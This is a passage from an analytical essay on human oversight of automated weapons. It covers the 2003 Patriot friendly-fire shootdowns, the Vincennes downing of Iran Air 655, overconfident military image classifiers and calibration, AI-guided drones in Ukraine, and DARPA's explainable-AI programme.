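After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley explains that they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the control system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

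On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission over central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its battalion's command centre, which also recorded a missile track. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front reported a missile too and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that these matching reports made the operators increasingly confident that the missile was real.

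The officer directing the engagement from the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, this officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Commanders had added the standby step to make the weapon safer, but because of it, an order to prepare the launchers caused one to fire.

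Hawley attributes the missile track to radar interference and believes that no missile existed. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could generate such "ghost tracks". The interceptor was a new type, the PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found White's aircraft there instead of a missile. Central Command's summary stated that operators had mistaken the jet for a missile and that the command centre had ordered the launch, but it did not explain how the mistake arose.

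If interference was the cause, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because one radar's signals could have caused the other's error. The same common-cause problem can defeat redundant equipment.

An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

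### Two of eleven engagements

US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the campaign, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft. CBS News and *Machine Failing* put the friendly-fire share at three of twelve, or 25 per cent, because they also count the F-16, although Patriot never fired at it.

The 18 per cent is the share of Patriot's engagements that were mistakes, so it depends on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, the figure would have been about 2 per cent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Both measures are valid, but a pilot would care most about the risk per sortie, and an officer deciding how far to trust a missile warning would care most about the share of engagements that were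 mistakes.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no missile caused damage or deaths. The missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, though the Board thought their short range still made them somewhat demanding targets. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that crews did not fire at six other missiles because of where they were expected to land.

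The Board also pointed out that about 60 batteries were monitoring those 41,000 flights, so Patriot had possibly millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a very rare fault was therefore likely to show up. Friendly flights outnumbered the missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one.

That ratio should have affected how far crews trusted a warning. Suppose the computer detects every real missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would give about four false warnings and nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. With the same software, in a raid of 100 missiles with 1,000 friendly flights in the area, practically every warning would be right. The Board concluded that a largely automatic procedure, and training to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to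 Iraq in 2003.

### Crews trained to trust the machine

The Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and remained puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. It also found that officials tended to assume that Patriot, the navy's Aegis ships and the air force's radar planes routinely shared what they saw. But the communication links and the means of matching one system's tracks with another's did not exist, and a battery could be "very much alone".

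The army's air-defence commander, Major General Michael Vane, separately asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine how the crews had performed. In an email, Vane described the problem of staying vigilant as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, who led the work, traced the shootdowns to decisions that went back years. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct this, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. CBS News reports friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one, a Patriot unit would have shot down a formation of four F-16s if its simulated missiles had been real.

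Users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The army's inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills", and the army often put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who did what they had been trained to do. Over some 25 years, upgrades had changed the operators' job from controlling a weapon to supervising a computer, but the army had not changed their training to match.

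Hawley argues more broadly that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. US policy required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, developers and users were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the controls. A person launched the missile at the Tornado, but if that person would have fired whenever the missile symbol appeared and IFF got no reply, a machine with no operator would have done the same.

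The evidence from 2003 supports this only in part. Patriot units saw many false missiles that they did not shoot at, but the computers corrected most of these errors without help, so it is hard to tell how often a sceptical crew prevented a shot. The Raytheon technician's warning suggests, though, that people who understood the system well could recognise some of its errors in time.

Hawley doubts that even good training is enough. People are bad at watching for rare events and at taking over suddenly when one occurs, and Hawley considers it in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. This is a problem for the Defense Science Board's main remedy, giving operators more involvement and control. More control helps little if the operator has ten seconds and no other source of information.

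Hawley still wants crews to have an automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, makes the same argument from a naval officer's perspective. The paper opens with an invented scenario in which a US destroyer in the South China Sea has its Aegis system set to require human permission. Supersonic missiles hit the ship within seconds of the first warning, before its own missiles can stop them. The scenario can't show how likely such an attack is, but it illustrates how always requiring a human check, which might have saved the Tornado, could leave a ship unable to defend itself in time.

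### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The Iranian air force had recently flown F-14 fighters from the same airfield. The airliner was heading towards the ship and did not answer its radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. The ship fired two missiles, which struck the aircraft eight nautical miles away.

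Aegis links a ship's radar to computers that can track several hundred ships and aircraft at once. It can automate much of an engagement, but it did not identify the airliner as a fighter. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe noted that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to recognise aircraft types, and that people still had to make that judgement.

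The wrong identification probably began with an IFF reply. An operator picked up a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, although the airliner was not sending it. The equipment accepted replies only from a distance set by the operator, called the "range gate", which had to be adjusted by hand to follow a moving aircraft. The operator had set it on the area around Bandar Abbas, so the reply may have come from another aircraft there. One officer suggested that the approaching aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre questioned the F-14 label. Crowe thought that the ship would probably have fired even without the label, because the crew had already designated the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile".

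In *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992), Nancy Roberts of the Naval Postgraduate School sets out the conflicting evidence about the airliner's altitude. The Aegis tapes show it climbing from take-off, but people at five separate consoles mistakenly described it as descending. The first report of falling altitude came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Crowe doubted that this report settled the decision.

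The error also reached the public when Crowe first stated that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it had been slower, climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously made the evidence fit. Five psychologists who testified to Congress also blamed predictable errors of judgement under stress, made worse by complex technology. They had read the official findings but not visited the ship. A navy medical team that did visit found it highly implausible that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all misread their displays in the same way. This finding comes from a report later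 quoted by Rogers, who as the ship's captain had an obvious interest in it.

In 1992 Kristen Ann Dotterway, an air force captain, proposed that the crew had correctly read data about the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes had given the airliner track number 4474, while another American ship, the USS Sides, was tracking it as 4131. *Machine Failing* describes how Aegis may have automatically switched the airliner to 4131 and attached 4474 to an American naval aircraft that was descending. Anyone on the Vincennes who then asked about 4474 would have received a true report of a descent. Normally a track coordinator would have noticed the conflict, but the crew had only about three minutes.

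The displays also made it hard to see whether an aircraft was climbing. They showed its altitude but not how fast it was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier versions of the equipment in the Vietnam War. He argued in the 1970s for an indicator of climb or descent but was overruled. Some later analysts think the crew simply mistook the aircraft's falling range for falling altitude.

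The radar data were accurate, but if Dotterway was right, the system gave a different aircraft the track number that the crew were using. It would then be misleading to attribute the error only to the crew. Nobody can now settle the question with much confidence. Aegis recorded radar data and radio traffic but not what the crew said to each other inside the ship. Nancy Roberts also notes that investigators were under pressure to finish quickly. A main team of seven officers reported 25 days after the shootdown. Their report does not include the track-number explanation, though Rogers says that they heard it.

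Less trust in machines would not obviously have saved the airliner. A display that showed the word "climbing" might have helped, if it referred to the right aircraft.

### Changes after the shootdowns

Nobody faced disciplinary action after the Vincennes investigation. The Secretary of Defense announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the Aegis displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe asked the navy to consider showing on the ship's large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, much as Jaffe had wanted.

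The first response to the Patriot shootdowns was much blunter. After the loss of the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain such permission, so the order in effect ended Patriot's part in the war. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign. Iraq happened to launch no further missiles for it to shoot at, so the harm this caution could have done never became visible. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

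Britain's review of the Tornado loss called for each aircraft to check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and for a cockpit warning triggered by any kind of IFF failure. The US Army rewrote much of Patriot's software. It also tried out a battalion-level coordination centre, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, so that two people in a van would no longer decide whether to fire. The Vincennes crew had misread an airliner's altitude in the same kind of combat information centre.

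Hawley observed the unit as it prepared for and took part in the main test of these changes, which ended in 2006. Friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the current training standard provided. Yet the request to release the software reported that all was well and mostly ignored these problems.

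Training later included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors now teach crews how to question a classification instead of accepting it. But the army did not greatly lengthen the training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they were fully proficient. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Complexity, organisation or software design

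*Machine Failing* uses both cases to test three explanations of military accidents. Normal accident theory attributes them to complexity and tight coupling, while high-reliability theory attributes them to how organisations train and manage people. Ding thinks both theories miss causes that arise before a weapon enters service, and gives more weight to the third explanation, which is how armed forces buy software. Armed forces usually follow a fixed "waterfall" sequence, from requirements through design to testing, and operators try the software only near the end.

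Normal accident theory fits some of the events well. Ghost tracks arose when radars affected one another in a way that crews could not see. If Dotterway's account is right, the swapped track numbers were a similar hidden interaction. Crews also had very little time to recover. Ding objects that most of Patriot's faults were familiar, not the novel interactions that the theory describes. This may be too strict a test. The faults at Three Mile Island were ordinary too, but the operators could not see how they combined. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents even though a member of the army's investigating team said Hawley's 1992 paper had predicted them. Specialists could foresee the kinds of error but not when they would occur. Still, "inevitable" is too strong a word for the loss of the Tornado. Tighter classification criteria would probably have prevented it, and a working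 link to headquarters might have.

The case for blaming poor organisation is stronger for Patriot than for the Vincennes. Hawley notes that Patriot units lacked the constant wariness of high-reliability organisations. Ding replies that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. That may be true of the Tornado, but it is less convincing for the F/A-18, because an officer who remembered what "ready" meant in automatic mode would not have given the order. A fellow officer told *Newsweek* that the tactical officer on the Vincennes was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on the screen. But Crowe judged that the captain and senior officers had acted reasonably, and even an excellent crew would have struggled with those displays.

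Ding's best evidence comes from Aegis. Jaffe recalled that RCA sent the navy a software specification, and that the navy's representatives then came for one meeting of a few hours. A report by Congress's audit office, published three weeks after the shootdown but based on interviews conducted before it, listed many weaknesses in the testing of Aegis. In sea trials, crews could often guess the direction, timing and type of the next simulated threat. Patriot's development was similar, with most evaluation left until the system was nearly complete.

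For contrast, Ding describes the software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers had worked closely with users from the start, and when the number of flights overloaded it, they made several fixes within 12 hours. This is encouraging, but it was a planning tool in a single operation, and no enemy was trying to deceive it. Ding also says that most American military software comes from the waterfall process, so the process alone can't explain why these weapons shot down the wrong aircraft when many others did not.

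It also does not explain why crews knew so little about Patriot's errors. Warning them that the computer sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles would have required no new software. Involving operators early is also not enough if nobody has to listen to them. RCA overruled an engineer who had the relevant combat experience, and in 2006 the army's testers found the familiar problems before the new Patriot software was released, but the release request did not address them.

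## A target recogniser that was confident and wrong

Patriot misclassified aircraft under rules that people had written, so engineers could find the faulty criteria and tighten them. A recogniser that learns from examples has no written criteria to correct. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described an experimental program of this kind that looked for surface-to-surface missiles. It did well under ideal conditions, but on images from a different sensor it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, yet reported 90 per cent confidence. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the confidence worried Simpson more than the low accuracy. He called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

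The first sensor looked for a single missile from an oblique angle, and the second looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Because several things changed at once, the test can't show which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson didn't say how many images the test involved. But even if there were only 20 detections, five of them correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true accuracy would run from about 9 to 49 per cent, well below 90.

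That program is now five years old, and recognisers have improved a great deal. But experiments published in 2026 still show the same weakness in some current models under some conditions.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier learns by trial and error until it can predict the labels of its training examples (Johnson, 2022, *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*). For each picture, it calculates a raw score for every class, such as "tank" or "lorry". Training converts these scores into percentages, measures how far the percentage for the correct label falls short of 100, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the shortfall. Developers then test the model on pictures they held back from training.

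During training, the model can reduce its error by using any feature that correlates with the label, even one that isn't part of the vehicle. If every launcher in the collection stands on concrete and every lorry on grass, a model can score well by telling concrete from grass. Testing it on pictures the developers held back won't expose this, because those pictures come from the same collection and contain the same coincidence.

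Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the effect in radar images, which armed forces value because radar works at night and in any weather. The standard collection, MSTAR, shows ten types of military vehicle, and a modern network identified the vehicle correctly in 99 per cent of the test images. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained the network again on what was left. It still got 73 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, it got 63 per cent right without the vehicles, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

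These results show that the shortcut was available. To find out whether it did any harm, Shaya trained the network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 97 per cent on held-back images of the training scenes to 23 per cent on the new ones. When Shaya restricted the network to a square around each vehicle, in both training and testing, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 31 per cent, so the wider background had caused some of the errors. But this recovered only eight points of the 74-point fall. Some of the rest may come from ground still visible inside the square, and some must have other causes.

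This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Training finds parameters that produce few errors on one set of pictures, but it does not penalise errors on other kinds of pictures. A change in viewing angle alone can cause many errors. Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and varied how steeply the radar pointed down. At angles the network had trained on, it identified more than 80 per cent of vehicles. The average was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

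More training on radar images did not fix the problem. A model first trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more than one first trained on ordinary photographs, and it got only 17 per cent right in the new scenes.

### Why the confidence score can stay high

A confidence score is usually the highest percentage produced by the last step of a model's calculation. The standard way to turn raw scores into percentages is to raise the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide each result by the total. Suppose a model has two classes, with raw scores of 4.2 and 2.0. The gap is 2.2, and e to the power 2.2 is about 9, so the first class gets nine times the share of the second, or 90 per cent against 10.

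Any picture that produces a gap of 2.2 gets 90 per cent, whether or not it resembles anything in the training data. The percentages must also add up to 100 across the classes the model was trained to recognise, so a picture of something else still has its 100 per cent divided among them unless developers have added a way to reject it. Training encourages large gaps, because raising a correct answer from 90 to 99 per cent still reduces the measured error.

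Operators can believe a detector's scores if it is calibrated, which *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines as having scores that match how often it is correct. Of 100 detections scored at 90 per cent, 90 should be right. With the air force's program, about 25 were right, so an operator who trusted the scores would have expected 10 errors and got about 75. Ignoring all detections scored below 80 per cent wouldn't have helped if the errors scored 90. If the program had made the same mistakes with scores of 25 per cent, it would have been no more accurate, but operators would have had a reason to check.

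Researchers often summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They sort N detections into groups by score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share that were correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of detections in group m. If all the air force program's detections fell in one group, its error would be |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65, where zero is perfect.

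Recent detectors vary widely in calibration error. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on road scenes in clear daylight and tested them in other conditions. Fog barely affected them. Rain cut their detection scores by 19 to 35 per cent, and night by 50 to 63 per cent. One detector, DETR, had a calibration error of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. Three others, from the YOLO family, stayed below 0.03 in all conditions, even though their detection scores fell by more than half at night.

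So distribution shift doesn't always produce false confidence. The YOLO result is only partly reassuring, though, because the calibration error excludes objects the detector fails to report. A detector can miss most of the trucks in a scene and still be well calibrated about the ones it finds. The figures for individual vehicle types are also uncertain, since the night images contained only 22 trucks.

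Developers can recalibrate a model by adjusting its confidence scores against labelled examples. The usual methods assume that these examples come from the conditions in which the model will be used, but such examples are difficult to get for a future battlefield. Recalibration also does not make the model better at its task. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores in fog, but the fog still made the detector less accurate at locating objects.

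Gaps in the training data can be hard for users to notice. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types at the angle used for testing, but on images of ten other types only at an angle 45 degrees away. It correctly identified 69 per cent of the test images of the 30 types and 9 per cent of those of the ten. It labelled about 90 per cent of the images of the ten types as one of the 30, compared with the 75 per cent expected from random guessing. A user who had seen it identify the 30 types fairly well would have little reason to suspect that it did worse on the others. Shaya calls these errors "confident" but reports no confidence scores, so that description is a plausible guess.

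The radar's angle is always known, so Shaya proposes that software compare it with the angles in the training library and send the image to an analyst when the gap is large. Because this check is outside the model, it works even if the model's own scores are worthless. However, it covers only the kinds of shift that somebody thought to measure.

### Camouflage and deception

Unlike bad weather, an enemy deliberately exploits a recogniser's weaknesses. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. On a 100-point scale that combines naming a vehicle with locating it, the detector scored 87 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 57 on camouflaged ones. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were photographed close up from the ground and were still plainly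 visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart once branches or netting covered the details.

The researchers then used an image generator to paint camouflage onto some of the training pictures. The score rose to 70 for real camouflaged vehicles, without falling for the others. Covering parts of the pictures with plain black bars instead raised it to 63, so much of the gain came from practice with partly hidden vehicles. The generator was poor at imitating multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to defeat several kinds of sensor, and training on those images didn't improve recognition of it. Synthetic data can therefore fill a gap that developers know about and can depict, but it is less useful against a disguise they haven't seen.

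Deception can also target the recogniser. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes that patterns designed for this purpose on clothing, vehicles or equipment can significantly reduce detection under realistic viewing conditions. Many of these patterns look conspicuous to people, so a soldier might immediately spot what the software misses. Jatho and Kroll report that some researchers think this vulnerability may be unavoidable with current methods. They conclude that armed forces should plan for deception, as they always have with camouflage, and make sure their decisions stay sound when it succeeds.

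### What a clean test record can show

Testers might try to establish how reliable the recogniser is by running it many times and counting failures. If it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures occur, a reasonable upper limit for p is the value that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

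After 30 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

Independent trials are hard to obtain. Three thousand frames of video from one flight over one tank are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. Similarly, radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, so Shaya avoided dividing images at random between training and testing.

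The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions in the tests. Three thousand daylight trials without a failure are almost no evidence of how the recogniser performs at night. Establishing the same bound separately for day, night, rain and snow would require 12,000 trials, and there are far more than four combinations of conditions. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Holland Michel warns that battlefields will always vary more than the limited data developers use to build and check a system. An enemy who learns where the recogniser fails can also make those conditions more common, and even a carefully measured failure rate will then be lower than the real one.

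### Drones that guide themselves in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has put machine recognition to far more use than any test range could. The most common form is terminal guidance, in which a weapon locks on to a target and completes the strike without further human intervention (Varenikova, New York Times, 2026). This is useful mainly because jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator just before impact. According to Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

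*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives the best-known success rates, around 10 to 20 per cent for manually flown drones and 70 to 80 per cent for those with autonomous navigation. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government (Breaking Defense, 2025), interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. They had good access to the facts, but the manufacturers also had products to sell. The report gives no count of strikes. It says that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine, which is consistent with the percentages, but both claims may come from the same people.

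The evidence for the Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of over 200 kilometres, is more recent but no stronger. A defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, most of them with AI guidance. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel that puts the Hornet's success rate above 80 per cent. A Russian source is poorly placed to count the drones that missed, and it may want to stress the threat even though it has no motive to advertise a Ukrainian weapon.

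Some people who work with the technology are less impressed. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told reporters for an article carried by Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged. A drone pilot quoted by Euromaidan Press called AI targeting "still raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with moving vehicles. Matviyuk's figure is compatible with an 80 per cent hit rate, because it measures how often software finds a target, while the hit rate measures how often a drone reaches a target once it has one. Neither figure shows how often a drone struck something it shouldn't have.

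CSIS lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among the main obstacles to automatic recognition, but it also credits AI with identifying decoys that fool the human eye. Both claims could be true of different decoys at different times, since each side keeps adapting.

The human role is shrinking. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that people still had to identify targets and retrain the models for new environments. In October 2026 a Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda's Vasyl Martyshchenko (2026) that the AI marks a target a kilometre away which the operator may not see. An operator who can't see the target has nothing to check the AI's choice against before approving it. In August 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had found a small Nvidia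 computer and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone. The software suggests that the drone could recognise objects, but it doesn't by itself prove that no operator had picked the target.

Ukrainian developers deal with distribution shift mainly by retraining. CSIS reports that they prefer small models trained on small datasets, which they can update quickly and run on cheap chips. One team that identifies drones by their sound needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type, and then updates all its sensors remotely. CSIS gives no comparable figure for the models that guide drones by camera. If developers replaced those models weekly, testers who wanted 3,000 clean trials of each version would have to run more than 400 a day. Even at 10,000 Hornets in three months, reaching 3,000 uses would take almost four weeks.

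### Better than a person, or better with a person

How reliable a recogniser needs to be depends partly on what it is compared with. General Mike Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, compared it with a human gunner in a 2021 interview that Jatho and Kroll quote. His hypothetical gunner had to identify 90 per cent of vehicles on flash cards to qualify, and Murray couldn't imagine a well-trained algorithm not doing better. The gunner would still decide whether the algorithm was right before firing.

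Jatho and Kroll reply that the flash cards test only a small part of what a gunner does. People can cope with a dirty lens or an unfamiliar scene, and they can ask why something might be a target. A classifier applies the patterns it has learned and produces an answer even when none of them fits. Jatho and Kroll want armed forces to test the person and the machine together. They also ask what a gunner under fire would do with a machine known to be right 98 per cent of the time when trained people manage 88 per cent, since the gunner might well just pull the trigger.

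In those test conditions, pulling the trigger would be sensible, since a gunner who always agreed with the machine would be right more often than one who ignored it. But suppose the machine's accuracy drops to 25 per cent in unfamiliar conditions, as the air force's did, while an unaided gunner's stays at 88. The gunner who always agrees then does worse than the unaided gunner once unfamiliar conditions make up more than about 14 per cent of cases. People get worse in bad conditions too, so the real threshold would probably be higher, but nobody could find it by testing only in familiar conditions.

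The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, also rejects comparing machines with humans, and argues for comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones. Reliability depends on the user as well as the surroundings, since even in a sandy desert a rifle will jam less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. A weapon's reliability should therefore be judged for a given task and a given user. Wood uses this against critics who call autonomous weapons too unreliable to be lawful, since a weapon that is unreliable in one place may be reliable in another.

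Ukraine's drones show why the choice of standard matters. If Matviyuk is right, the software finds fewer than half of the targets, and a good observer might beat it on flash cards. But if the CSIS figures are even roughly right, operators with terminal guidance hit far more often than operators without it, because jamming severely hampers those who have to steer the drone all the way to the target. The same equipment could therefore fail Murray's test and pass Wood's, at least when used against military targets that a person has chosen.

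Wood's standard places a heavy burden on users. Wood gives the example of an anti-radiation missile that homes in on a civilian radio source. The missile did what its makers said it would, and the fault lies with whoever fired it where civilian transmitters were operating. That is fair when the user knows the weapon's limits. But when a recogniser reports 90 per cent confidence in conditions where it fails, its operator has no warning of those limits, and skill with the equipment may not reveal them. For Wood's approach to work with learned models, somebody has to find the limits first and tell the user when the weapon has passed them.

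## DARPA's programme on explainable AI, and what explanations do to users

An explanation might alert an operator to an error that a recognition program's confidence score does not reveal. An operator who learned that the program had identified a missile launcher by the concrete beneath it would know not to rely on the program to find launchers in a field. From 2017 to 2021 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran the best-known programme to develop such explanations. Explanation methods have helped engineers find faults in models, but there is much less evidence that they help users tell good advice from bad.

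### Why the calculation contains no reasons

A neural network turns a picture into a label through a long series of simple calculations. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. In the simplest design, each unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on if it is above zero. A thousand such units need about 150 million weights. The next layer does the same with these totals, and the last layer produces a raw score for each class. Image networks reuse weights across the picture to reduce the number needed, but they also have many layers. Large language models have billions of weights.

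Anyone with a copy of the network can repeat the calculation and get the same answer, but no step in the calculation explains why the network gave that answer. A weight that raises the score for a tank in one picture also affects the scores for lorries, barns and trees, and its effect depends on thousands of other weights.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it given enough time and skill, but don't have them. Retraining a model every few weeks makes this worse, because a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, can understand it, for example because its layers have no meaning that a person can identify. Wood and Rebera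 think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Their claim about opacity in practice is hard to dispute, but the claim about opacity in principle goes further and may not remain true, since researchers have begun to work out what some internal parts of networks do.

### What DARPA's teams built

The programme aimed to make models more explainable without losing accuracy, and to enable people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them (survey quoted in Wood, 2024, *Explainable AI in the military domain*). Appropriate trust is a demanding aim, because a good explanation should lower people's trust when the model is wrong.

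DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The teams worked on helping analysts sift through images and other data, and on helping operators supervise autonomous machines. They and other researchers at the time used methods such as heat maps, simpler stand-in models and what-if examples.

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most affected a network's output. In the simplest version, software calculates how much the score for "tank" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colours the most influential pixels red. If the red falls on the turret, the user may conclude that the network has recognised a turret.

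A stand-in model imitates the network for one picture at a time. The software divides the picture into patches, hides different combinations of them, and records the network's score each time. It then fits a simple sum to the results. For the launcher on concrete, the sum might be:

score ≈ 0.1 + 0.7 × (concrete visible) + 0.1 × (launcher visible)

With both visible, the score is 0.9. With the launcher hidden, it is still 0.8, so the network is mostly detecting concrete.

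Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin tried this method in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), just before the DARPA programme began. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier before they saw explanations of its predictions, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The group was small and unusually expert, but the result shows that an explanation can reveal a shortcut that a good test score does not.

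A what-if example describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. A Patriot crew might have benefited from one in 2003. If the screen had shown the message "This object would have been classified as an aircraft if it had answered the IFF query", the crew would have known not to treat the missing reply as separate evidence. Patriot's criteria were hand-written, so producing the message would not have required research into neural networks, but the crew would still have needed time to read it.

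David Gunning and colleagues reviewed the programme in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021). About 12,700 people took part in the teams' user studies, most of them unsupervised, on services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but did not always perform better with them. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Some teams found that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, as DARPA had hoped.

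### Convincing explanations that were wrong

Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of heat map in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took the network that the maps were meant to explain and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until it could no longer classify anything. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then change completely. Some did, but maps made by a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed. They looked much like the output of a program that traces the edges in a picture. People had found such maps persuasive because they highlighted the outlines of objects, which people would expect a good network to use.

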